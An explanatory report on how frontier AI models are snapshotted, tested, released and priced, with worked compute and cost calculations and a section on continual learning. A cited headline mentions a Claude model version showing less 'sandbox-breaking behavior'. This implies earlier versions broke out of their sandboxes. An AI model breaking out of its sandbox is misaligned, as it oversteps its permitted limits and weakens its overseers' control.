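# Model snapshots and staged release: what it costs to train and serve a frontier model, and how each version is tested

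## Snapshots, release stages and the parts of a training run

Developers release a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, under a single name, but they save many copies of it at intervals throughout training. These copies are usually called snapshots, though many engineers call them checkpoints. Developers run some snapshots inside the company, give others to outside testers, and put one on sale, which they often replace within months. In a staged release, they open a model to a few users, or with few functions, and widen access later. Deciding which snapshot to release, to whom and after what tests requires some knowledge of how a model is made.

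### Parameters and tokens

A large language model consists of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that does arithmetic with them. The program receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is. It picks one, appends it and runs again until the answer is complete. Engineers call this process serving, or inference. The parameters change only during training.

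Not every parameter takes part in every token. Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which most of the parameters sit in separate blocks, the experts, and a small router sends each token through a few of them. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, give a simplified count:

total parameters = always-used parameters + N × parameters per expert

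active parameters = always-used parameters + K × parameters per expert

Here N is the number of experts and K is the number that process each token. With 128 experts and K = 4, each token uses about 3% of the experts, but a larger share of the whole model, because some parts run for every token. One of their configurations has 166.7 billion parameters in total, of which 8.4 billion are active for each token. The number of active parameters largely determines how much arithmetic a token takes, but a snapshot has to store all 166.7 billion.

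### From pre-training to reinforcement learning

The model's parameters start as random numbers. In each step of pre-training, the model predicts the next token at every point in a large batch of text, the training software measures how wrong the predictions were, and a procedure called the optimiser shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete run at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute that publishes its models with their data and intermediate snapshots. Pre-training of the 32-billion-parameter model covered 5.5 trillion tokens at about 8 million per step, or well over half a million steps. Two shorter phases of the same kind of training followed. Mid-training used text that Ai2 had selected for mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the last phase used long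 documents so that the model could handle long inputs.

Post-training then turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent. Ai2 did this in three parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked answers. In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the optimiser makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Everything up to the end of the long-document phase took about 47 days and post-training took about nine, though those nine days included many separate runs. For fine-tuning alone, Ai2 tried four learning rates side by side (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters), then spent half a day testing and merging the results. Merging usually means averaging the parameters of several snapshots, so the merged model may not match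 any single run at any point in its training.

Frontier companies publish far less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes training in a few paragraphs, as pre-training followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards.) The phases are the same as Ai2's, but their proportions may well differ.

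### What a snapshot contains

To serve a model, a company needs the parameters and nothing else from the training run. To continue the run it needs more, because most developers use optimisers with a memory. The common one, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter. One, m, averages the recent gradients, which are the directions and strengths in which the data pushed that parameter. The other, v, averages their squares. The update is

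new value = old value − learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

with ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A parameter that the data keeps pushing the same way moves far, and one that it pushes back and forth barely moves. Without m and v the optimiser has to start again with no history. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), which presents a tool for making checkpoints smaller, the result can be large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes. In *DataStates-LLM* (2026), another work on checkpoint software, the optimiser's state counts as essential for a successful restart.

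Tao and colleagues list what their own snapshots hold:

| Part | Bytes per parameter | Size for 166.7 billion parameters | Needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, at 32-bit precision | 4 | 621 GiB | serving and resuming |
| Running average of gradients | 4 | 621 GiB | resuming |
| Running average of squared gradients | 4 | 621 GiB | resuming |
| Step counters, place in the data, random-number state | almost none | under 0.1 GiB | resuming |

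The whole checkpoint takes up 1,863 GiB. A copy for serving, with each parameter rounded to 16 bits, would take up about 310 GiB, a sixth as much. *LLMTailor* says a full checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. Counting the 16-bit copy, which Ai2 rebuilds after loading instead of storing, would bring Ai2's ratio from six to about seven.

Snapshots mainly protect a training run against hardware failures. According to figures in *BitSnap* (2025), training crashed twice a day for OPT, an older Meta model, and eight times a day for Meta's Llama 3.1. Each snapshot can also be the starting point for a new branch of training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports a training rerun of a small OLMo 2 model in which each stage started where the previous one ended. The researchers saved a snapshot every 1,000 updates in mid-training and fine-tuning, every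 500 updates in preference tuning and every 200 steps in RL.

The resulting snapshots form a tree rather than a single sequence. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 snapshots of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three from a branch for long reasoning, three from a branch for short direct answers, and six trained with RL directly from the base. The short-answer branch splits off from the reasoning branch after fine-tuning.

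### Three meanings of "version"

People use "version" to mean a snapshot, a numbered release, or a form of access. These fail to match often enough to cause mistakes about what somebody tested.

Snapshots from one run have different parameters because the model keeps training between them, whether for an hour or a month. Most snapshots never get a public name.

A version number is a label that a developer gives to a chosen snapshot, and it is a poor guide to how much training the model received. According to Ettinger and colleagues, Ai2 produced Olmo 3.1 Think 32B by continuing its best RL run for another 21 days after releasing Olmo 3, so the model is a later snapshot of a run from which Ai2 had already released one. Another developer might use the same ".1" for a model it trained from scratch.

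Access can change while the parameters stay the same. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products "sharing identical model weights". Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Vetted users can apply for Mythos, where Anthropic relaxes some of those blocks. One product can also use more than one model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when the filters of Fable 5.2 block a request, Anthropic sends back an answer from an Opus model instead, using Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

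The public never sees some versions of a model. Anthropic states in the Mythos Preview card that it takes snapshots at various points in training, and that different versions exist during training, including a "helpful only" one without any safeguards. Unless the card notes otherwise, its results come from the final snapshot with safeguards on. A helpful-only version is used to measure what a model could do for a user if no safeguards limited it. It is easy to confuse with a trusted-access product such as Mythos 5.1, partly because Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one part of its card as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none. The first description fits the rest of the card better, since Anthropic also tested a separate helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1.

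Customers who build software on a model can call it by a pinned name, which always refers to the same snapshot, or by an alias, which moves to the current one. In 2025, according to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, the company typically moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of release, and it recommended pinned names for products. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that newer Claude names are also pinned, although they carry no date and so look like aliases. The parameters behind each name never change, and an update gets a new name. A pinned model can still behave a little differently from one month to the next, because Anthropic changes the software around it, including the safety filters and the rules for picking tokens.

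### One model from first step to replacement

Suppose a company trains a model called Heron. On the first day its parameters are random and nobody could use it for anything. The training software saves a full snapshot every thousand steps or so, and only the team running the training, with its automatic tests, can reach them. Some companies check for dangerous abilities this early. Microsoft's policy, one of twelve in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), provides for a first screening during pre-training and another when it ends. (METR is a non-profit that tests frontier models.)

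Heron already exists under European law. In the European Commission's guidelines, as quoted by PPC Land, a model's lifecycle begins at "the start of the large pre-training run". The law firm Freshfields reads the guidelines as treating a model as the same one through development, sale and use, unless someone else significantly modifies it. So to the Commission, one model covers many snapshots, including all of the copies below.

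Pre-training ends with a snapshot that predicts text well but does not yet act as an assistant. Two teams copy this snapshot, one to start post-training for the product and the other to produce the helpful-only version. That version goes to the few employees who test for dangerous capabilities, and most of their colleagues cannot open it.

Internal deployment begins part-way through RL, when the company decides that snapshot A is good enough to work with and lets its own staff use it to write code and run experiments. RL continues, and two weeks later staff switch to snapshot B. Outsiders have no access and may not know that Heron exists. With Mythos Preview this period lasted about six weeks, from 24 February 2026, when Anthropic opened an early version to its staff after a day of internal review, to 7 April, when it published the system card.

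When RL ends, the company picks snapshot C as its release candidate, the version it will release unless the final tests reveal a reason not to. Staff have access to C by this point, but the public doesn't have access to any of the snapshots. Outside testers, including government institutes, also get access now. If they had to start before C was ready, they will have done part of their work on B. They may also receive the helpful-only version. For the 5.1 models, Anthropic engaged outside evaluators to test iterations with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

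Next, in a limited preview, a few dozen partner organisations may use C under a contract that restricts what they do with it. The company watches how they use it and works on its filters. Then it opens C to everybody, with the filters on, and calls it Heron 1. Security researchers who pass a check get C with some filters off. All three groups use the same parameters, under different contracts and with different software around them.

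Real launches can depart from this. Instead of opening Mythos Preview to the public, Anthropic launched a different model in June 2026. It released that model as Fable 5 for general use and as Mythos 5 for a small group, and let the preview's users move to Mythos 5.

Some months later, the company has trained Heron further and releases snapshot D as Heron 1.1. Customers who use the moving alias get D without changing their code. Those who pinned C keep it until its retirement date. After that, no one outside the company can run C, though the company may keep the files. The vetted researchers get D with the looser filters. Staff have moved on to an early snapshot of Heron 2.

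C's parameters did not change between its last test and its retirement. The technology does not require this. The company had saved the optimiser's state and could have kept training Heron on its users' conversations, serving a slightly different model every day. Why do developers freeze a model before they serve it? D, which is C with some more training, raises a second question. If testers spent weeks on C but get only a few days with D, how much of what they found out about C can they still rely on?

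## Calculating what training and serving cost

Developers freeze a model before serving it partly because training is more expensive. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as processing it for a user, and training needs about eight times as much memory as serving. Anyone who knows a model's size can check both ratios by counting operations and bytes. Converting them into dollar costs is harder, because a rented chip can spend most of its time waiting for data, and the wait depends on the job.

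### Arithmetic per token

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices, and running the model consists mostly of multiplying by them. For each token, an active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. That makes two FLOP, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The formula for experts in the previous section used N for the number of experts. From here on, N is the number of active parameters, and the forward pass, which turns a token into a prediction, takes

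forward pass ≈ 2N FLOP per token

Serving needs only the forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. The software goes back through the model's layers from last to first, and at each layer it makes two calculations, each as large as the forward one. One gives the gradient for the layer's parameters, which the optimiser needs for its update. The other gives the gradient for the layer's inputs, without which the software could not go on to the layer before. The backward pass therefore takes about 4N, and

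training ≈ 2N + 4N = 6N FLOP per token

These rules go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Meta's report on a coding model, *CWM* (2025), derives them the same way, and so does *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a tutorial from Google DeepMind. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still estimates that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass for current reasoning models. The optimiser adds little computation because it updates each parameter once per batch, and a batch may hold tens of millions of tokens.

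The rules leave out some of the work of attention, the part of the model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Comparing a token with everything before it takes more arithmetic the longer the text is. In *Scaling Laws*, the fuller formula for the forward pass is

2N + 2 × layers × context length × width

where the width is the number of values that represent a token inside the model. Take a model with 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and 32 billion active parameters, which are the dimensions of Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. With 4,096 tokens of context, the length Moonshot used for most of pre-training, the second term adds about 6% to 2N. With 128,000 tokens it is almost twice as large as 2N.

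When Moonshot designed the model, it found that doubling the number of attention heads, the units that make these comparisons, would raise the arithmetic of serving by 83% at a length of 128,000 tokens (*Kimi K2 Technical Report*, 2025). An increase that large implies that attention already accounted for most of the work. The backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass for attention too, so training still takes three times as much as serving at the same length. But users often send much longer texts than a model sees in pre-training, and serving a token near the end of a long coding session can take about as much arithmetic as training on a short-context token.

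### Memory per parameter

The memory needed to serve the model depends on its total number of parameters, because the router may send the next token to any expert. At 16-bit precision, each parameter takes 2 bytes.

The usual figure for training comes from *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced a method for spreading a training run's memory over many chips. It assumes the Adam optimiser and mixed precision, in which the chips do the forward and backward passes with 16-bit numbers for speed and the optimiser keeps 32-bit numbers for accuracy. Each parameter then needs

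- 2 bytes for its 16-bit value
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit copy of its value
- 8 bytes for Adam's two running averages

or 16 bytes altogether. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) keeps the same count. Ai2's snapshots hold only the last 12 bytes, but a training run needs room for all 16.

Besides the 16 bytes per parameter, training needs memory for activations, the results that each layer produces in the forward pass and that the backward pass uses again. Their size per parameter isn't fixed, because they grow with the number of tokens the chips process at once. *ZeRO* gives the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its weights took up only 3 gigabytes, but researchers could not train it on a 32-gigabyte chip with the standard software of the time. Sixteen bytes per parameter would have taken 24 gigabytes, leaving 8 for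 activations and everything else.

Moonshot had the same problem with K2 on a much larger scale. The 16-bit parameters and 32-bit gradients took up about 6 terabytes, spread over 256 chips. Together with the optimiser's state, they left too little memory for the activations. The training software discarded activations that took little computation to recalculate, compressed some others to 8 bits and moved the rest to the host computers' ordinary memory. Recalculating activations adds arithmetic that the 6N rule does not include.

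A serving system can discard most activations immediately. For each conversation, it keeps a store of attention's intermediate results for earlier tokens, usually called the key-value cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. The cache grows with the number and length of conversations, and on a busy service it can fill a large part of the memory.

### Kimi K2.5 as a worked example

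Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 on K2 and has published enough about K2.5 to fill in the formulas. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives 1.04 trillion total parameters, of which 32 billion are active.

| | Serving | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per token | 2 × 32 billion = 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP | 6 × 32 billion = 1.92 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
| Memory per parameter | 2 bytes | 16 bytes |
| Memory for 1.04 trillion parameters | about 2 terabytes | about 17 terabytes |
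| Further memory | key-value cache | activations |

The 17-terabyte figure assumes the standard recipe. Moonshot trained with its own optimiser, MuonClip, so its actual figure was different. Serving can take less memory than the table shows, because many companies round the parameters further after training. At 4 bits each, K2.5's parameters would fit into about half a terabyte.

The same two rules give the point at which a model has used as much arithmetic for serving as for training. If the company trained on D tokens and then serves X tokens, the two are equal when

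2N × X = 6N × D, so X = 3D

Model size cancels out. X includes both the tokens users send and those the model generates. The formula leaves out long-context attention and RL.

Moonshot started K2.5 from a nearly finished snapshot of K2 and trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. That took roughly 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and serving K2.5 uses the same amount of compute after 45 trillion tokens. But K2 had already trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Including those raises D to about 30 trillion and the break-even point to 90 trillion, so D depends partly on whether a reused model's earlier training is counted. A.X K2, a Korean model with 33 billion active parameters, uses almost the same compute per token as K2.5, but it trained on only about 8.5 trillion tokens, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). It breaks even after serving 25.5 trillion.

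The more people use a model, the sooner serving it has used as much compute as training it did. In *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing and money behind AI, cites an old statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day. Models of that time trained on about 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, one of them would have reached this point after 300 days, and K2.5 would need 450.

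### Why equal arithmetic can take unequal time

These calculations treat all FLOPs equally, but jobs differ in utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that they achieve. Utilisation is usually low when generating text.

A model can process a whole prompt in a single forward pass because all of the prompt's tokens are available from the start. But it generates the answer one token at a time, so *Performance Foundations* counts one pass for the prompt, then one pass after another for each token of the answer. The chips have to fetch the parameters from memory again for each pass.

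An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision and read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory. It can therefore do about 300 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte. Generating text for one person takes only 2 FLOP for every two-byte parameter, or one FLOP per byte, so the chip would spend more than 99% of its time waiting for data from memory.

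The remedy is to process many conversations together, so that the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. With about 300 conversations, the chip would spend about as long on arithmetic as on reading memory. A mixture-of-experts model needs far more conversations. K2.5 uses 8 of its 384 experts for each token, so each expert processes on average one token in 48, and it would take around 14,000 conversations at once to give every expert 300 tokens to process together. Key-value caches add to the memory the chip has to read, because each belongs to a single conversation and must be read separately. The same model therefore costs more per token when only a few people use it, as in a limited preview.

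Memory is expensive as well as slow, making up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's page *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI started from the supply of memory when it estimated in October 2026 how many AI agents the world's chips could run.

Prices show a similar pattern. The software company Cursor made its coding model, Composer 2.5, by training K2.5 further, without changing the number of parameters. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the model's prices as 50 cents per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, although by the 2N rule both kinds of token take the same amount of arithmetic. A faster mode costs six times as much for both. Cursor does not explain why the faster mode costs more, but a company can speed up generation by running fewer conversations on each chip, which raises the chip cost per conversation. Prices are only indirect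 evidence of cost because they include profit.

RL has the same weakness, since much of it is generation. Moonshot, for example, has K2.5 generate several answers to each problem. A token that the model generates and then learns from takes 2N + 6N = 8N FLOP, a quarter of it for generation. But if generation achieves 5% utilisation and training 25%, generation takes more than 60% of the time, and overall utilisation is 12.5%. Attempts that call outside tools, such as a program that runs the model's code, can lower utilisation further because the chips wait for a result.

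### From FLOP to dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, set out the conversion that Epoch AI uses:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. They use the peak speed of the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, which is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. They assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour and, for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, a utilisation of 15% to 35%. This utilisation is lower than Epoch AI usually assumes because data moves more slowly within and between H800s.

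With these figures, K2.5's 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 3.2 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation, or $6.5 million at $2 an hour. Within the ranges, the cost could be as low as $3.5 million or as high as $16 million. These estimates exclude the cost of training K2, RL, and earlier experiments.

For RL, Denain and Wu state two different ranges, 5% to 20% in the text of the article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. The choice matters a good deal:

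| Work | Utilisation | Cost of 10²⁴ FLOP at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning | 15–35% | $1.6–3.7 million |
| RL, range in the text | 5–20% | $2.8–11 million |
| RL, range in the appendix | 1–10% | $5.6–56 million |

The appendix describes the simulation behind the published results, so those results probably use its range. The discrepancy makes little difference for a model with little RL, but it could change the estimated cost of the run severalfold if the developer used as much arithmetic for RL as for pre-training.

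Low utilisation also moves the break-even between training and serving. In dollars, serving catches up after

3D × (serving utilisation ÷ training utilisation)

tokens. If serving ran at 5% and training at 25%, K2.5 would need 9 trillion served tokens instead of 45 trillion. That is an extreme case, because it treats all served tokens as generated, and chips read prompts much more efficiently than they write answers. Still, the 3D rule should be taken as a statement about arithmetic only. The bills for serving a popular model may overtake those for its training a good deal earlier.

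The price of a chip-hour varies too. Anthropic usually books its computing 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter of 2026 it ran short and bought $5 billion worth at short notice, which according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. Training costs a company little extra when it uses chips that are already paid for and would otherwise sit idle. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that most chips in Amazon's Rainier data centre served Claude's users, and that Anthropic used some of them for training runs in the evening and paused those runs by day. Training during the day could cost a company the revenue from the customers it displaces.

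### What companies spend

Company accounts divide computing between serving customers and a second category, usually called research and development (R&D), which covers training, experiments and much else. Epoch AI has estimated this split for OpenAI in 2024 and for Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* also analyses figures from the prospectus Anthropic filed before going public.

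| Company and period | R&D computing | Serving customers | Serving as share of all computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.2 billion | $1.02 billion | 44% |
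| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | $2.38 billion | 27% |

The most reliable figures are those for MiniMax and Z.ai, which come from documents the companies had to publish when they went public. OpenAI's come from investor documents that journalists saw before 2024 was over. They list $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, the latter spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion for research in 2024, for a total of $5 billion. The $1.8 billion for serving presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Anthropic's full-year 2025 figures come from press reports of its projections. In the two rows from the prospectus, Tom's Hardware estimated the R&D part by subtraction, after allowing for free use of Claude.

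By September 2026, Epoch AI had newer figures for OpenAI. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between R&D and serving, and planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, around three times as much as the year before. In November, Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter and estimated that this spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

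Only a small part of R&D spending goes to the training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs, including post-training, used 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. The rest went to testing ideas at smaller scale, generating training data, and training models that were never released. MiniMax's share is high mainly because of its video generator, Hailuo. Without it, the estimate falls to about 12%.

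These percentages are rough. GPT-4.5 accounts for a large part of OpenAI's, and Epoch AI assumed that it took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour each. The lowest values give a cost of $130 million, and the highest give $1.2 billion. For MiniMax, Denain and Wu put R&D computing at $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, but Epoch AI's other analysis gives $142 million for the last nine of those months, so at least one figure is almost certainly wrong. Final runs would still be a minority of R&D computing at all three companies under any plausible correction.

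So "R&D" in these accounts covers more than training in the sense of the 6N rule. A good part of it is running models to generate data, produce attempts for RL, test snapshots, and help staff with their own work. Staff use is growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling about every month in October 2026. A token that Claude writes for an Anthropic engineer takes the same 2N FLOP as one for a customer, but in Tom's Hardware's breakdown it falls under training, research and internal use.

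### The argument for equal budgets

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute* argues that training and serving should cost about the same. It starts by observing that developers can often spend more on one to save on the other. For example, a company can train a smaller model on more text than would be most economical for training alone, and get the quality of a larger model that costs more to serve. Or it can save on training and have the model think longer or try several times when it answers. Epoch AI draws on an earlier survey by Villalobos and Atkinson, who concluded that each such technique can cut one cost by about a factor of ten while raising the other by somewhat more than that.

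Suppose a company uses 1 unit of computing for training and 100 for serving. If it trains with 10 units, it can serve at the same quality with 10, and the total falls from 101 to 20. A company that uses far more computing for training than for serving would reduce its total by training with less and serving with more.

The general version allows for unequal exchange rates. Say that β factors of ten in training buy α factors of ten in serving, with T units going to training and I to serving. A small step t along the trade-off changes the total to

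T × 10^(βt) + I × 10^(−αt)

The total is lowest where its derivative is zero. Setting the derivative to zero at t = 0 gives βT = αI, so training should get the share α / (α + β). If one extra factor of ten in training saved two in serving, the best split would be two thirds for training and one third for serving. The two budgets stay fairly close even when the tradeoff is uneven, because one would be ten times the other only if α and β differed by a factor of ten, and none of the techniques in the survey comes near that. Training smaller models on more text traded 1.2 factors of ten in training for 0.7 in serving, which implies a training share of 37%. Repeated attempts that can be checked with little compute traded 3 for 6, which implies a share of 67%.

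This trade-off concerns the training of a particular model, which accounts for less than half of R&D spending. The companies' R&D totals therefore don't necessarily contradict it, although Z.ai spent twenty times as much on R&D computing as on serving, and Anthropic about two and a half times as much in the first half of 2026. An experiment that finds a better training method may lower both budgets. Comparing final runs with serving is fairer, though the periods do not match exactly. On that basis, OpenAI spent roughly $500 million on training and $1.8 billion on serving in 2024. MiniMax spent around $32 million on final runs and $38 million on serving. Z.ai spent about $27 million on final runs over twelve months and $9 million on serving in the second half of that period. In each pair, the larger figure is less than ten times the smaller.

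Growth also distorts the comparison. A company trains a model before it can serve it, so each year's training bill is for a model that will meet the next year's demand. If computing grows fourfold a year and training comes six months before serving, a company that spends equally on both over each model's life will appear to spend twice as much on training at any one time. Anthropic's recent ratio is close to this, but that may be a coincidence because its R&D figure includes much besides training.

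Epoch AI mentions several weaknesses of its own argument. Developers may run out of ways to make serving cheaper, in which case serving could dominate however much they spend on training. Computing power usually costs less if a company buys it later. The calculation also assumes that developers know in advance how much people will use a model, and this assumption looks the weakest given what has happened since. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, describes an environment in which "customer demand exceeds available compute". The company's serving bill therefore partly reflects how many chips it could get, and its split between training and serving may not be the one it would have chosen. The argument is good evidence that neither budget should be far larger than the other for long, but developers can't use it to decide whether to plan for a ratio of one to three or three to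 one.

### How use decides the total

In mid-2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens seemed to be rising much faster than the capacity to serve them. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the cost of a unit of computing is falling steeply, but total spending keeps climbing because use is growing even faster.

Training on a token takes more computation than serving one, but a training run ends, while serving continues for as long as people use the model. At a trillion tokens a day, serving K2.5 would take 45 days to use as much computation as its 15-trillion-token training run. At ten billion a day, it would take more than twelve years, and the developer would have replaced the model long before then.

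## Deciding whether to keep training a model while it serves users

Training a model on 1% of the tokens it serves would add only 3% to the computation needed to serve it, so the cost of training can't be the main reason developers usually serve frozen parameters. Cost does rule out some forms of live training, especially training a separate copy of a large model for each user. With a single shared model, the bigger obstacles are that further training damages what the model has already learned and that every update produces a model nobody has tested.

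### Where new knowledge can go

A frozen model can use new information if the software puts it in the prompt. The software can keep a record of earlier work there, or it can save short notes separately and fetch the relevant ones for each task. Notes can hold anything that can be written down, such as a changed refund rule or a warning about a method that failed. People can read the notes and delete any that are wrong.

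*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested such notes on 97 customer-service tasks for a bank. The agent could always search about 700 policy documents, and it tried each task four times. In one condition, it wrote itself a lesson after each attempt, knowing only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received a correction after a failure, showing the right sequence of actions. With Mistral Large, an open model, the success rate rose to 1.6 times the baseline without corrections and 2.6 times with them. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections. Mistral also gained 22 percentage points from reading notes that Claude had written.

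These gains are partly due to the design of the test. Each task came up four times, and a correction contained the answer to a task the agent was about to see again. Tablan and colleagues work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

A more elaborate system does not always do better than a long prompt. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* gives AI systems 301 tasks in six sequences, in which experience from earlier tasks can help with later ones. The two top-ranked systems learn from earlier tasks in their context. The best one, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, earns an average reward of 0.196 and costs $30. The agent program Claude Code, running the same model, comes third with 0.185 and costs $39. A model can also rely too heavily on its notes. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, Kimi K2.5 tends to mention a note from the start of its context even when the note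 is irrelevant to the task, while Claude ignores the irrelevant note.

Some lessons are hard to write down, such as which of two correct edits a programmer will prefer. A developer may want to teach these by changing the model's parameters. The developer can update one model that all customers share, every few hours or every few months. A shared model can learn what many users have in common, but training it on one customer's secrets is risky because it might repeat them to another.

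The developer can instead give each user separate parameters. A full copy of the model could learn anything that further training can teach. An adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to a frozen model, has less capacity but can still learn one user's facts and preferences.

Test-time training updates a model's parameters using material from the current task before the model answers. It usually discards the update afterwards, so the model can adapt to an unusual document or puzzle but starts the next task from the same snapshot.

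### The arithmetic of training on served tokens

Serving a token takes 2N FLOP and training on it takes 6N, where N is the number of active parameters. If a company trains once on a fraction f of the tokens it serves, the arithmetic per served token is

2N + f × 6N = 2N × (1 + 3f)

Training on every token (f = 1) therefore brings the total arithmetic to 4 times that of serving alone, training on a tenth brings it to 1.3 times, and training on a hundredth to 1.03 times. Federico Cassano, research lead for Cursor's Composer 2, uses the same ratio in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, counting training as three forward passes. Repeated use counts towards f, so a company that trains ten times on 1% of its tokens has an f of 0.1.

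If Kimi K2.5 served a trillion tokens a day and f were 0.01, the company would train on 10 billion tokens a day, which takes 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. At the prices and 25% utilisation of the earlier example, this would take about 2,200 chip-hours and cost about $4,300 a day. A group of 256 chips would finish each day's training in eight and a half hours.

Training on live use saves the 2N FLOPs per token that ordinary RL uses to generate attempts, because the company has already generated the answer for a customer.

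### Private copies and adapters

K2.5 takes up about 2 terabytes at 16-bit precision, so giving 1,000 users a private copy each would take 2 petabytes. One copy fills at least 25 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 per chip-hour, keeping one user's copy loaded costs $1,200 a day, even when it is idle.

Those chips would also spend nearly all their time waiting for data, because they would have to read each user's parameters separately. Each time the chips read the parameters, a private copy with one conversation processes one token, while a busy shared model processes about 300, so each token generated by the private copy can take up to 300 times as much chip time. A company could keep the copies on disk and load each one when its user comes online, but the user would have to wait and the chips would do nothing useful during loading.

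Adapters avoid most of this. In the usual design, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the developer freezes a large matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then uses

W + B × A

If W has d rows and d columns, full training changes d² numbers. The adapter has only 2rd numbers, where the rank r is the narrow dimension of A and B. With d = 7,168 and r = 16, that is about 229,000 numbers instead of 51 million.

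Suppose a company adapts four such matrices in each of 61 layers, which is roughly the scale of K2.5, although its matrices have other shapes. The adapter has 56 million parameters and takes up 112 megabytes at 16 bits, so a thousand of them need 112 gigabytes instead of 2 petabytes. Training also takes less arithmetic because the software can skip computing gradients for the frozen parameters, which is one of the two calculations in the backward pass. Training then takes about 4N operations per token, and the factor becomes 1 + 2f.

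Adapters add proportionally more reading on a very busy service, because users can share each reading of the frozen model but the chips have to read every adapter separately. If 14,000 conversations share K2.5, one reading of the whole model serves 14,000 tokens, or about 150 megabytes per token. A different 112-megabyte adapter for each conversation would increase the amount read by about three quarters and take up another 1.6 terabytes of memory. A company can reduce both by using a lower rank or by giving one adapter to a whole organisation.

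RL with adapters works on very large models. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops the serving software SGLang, trained an adapter for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on the same chips that generated the model's attempts. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics contest rose from 43.3% to 76.7% over 12 hours.

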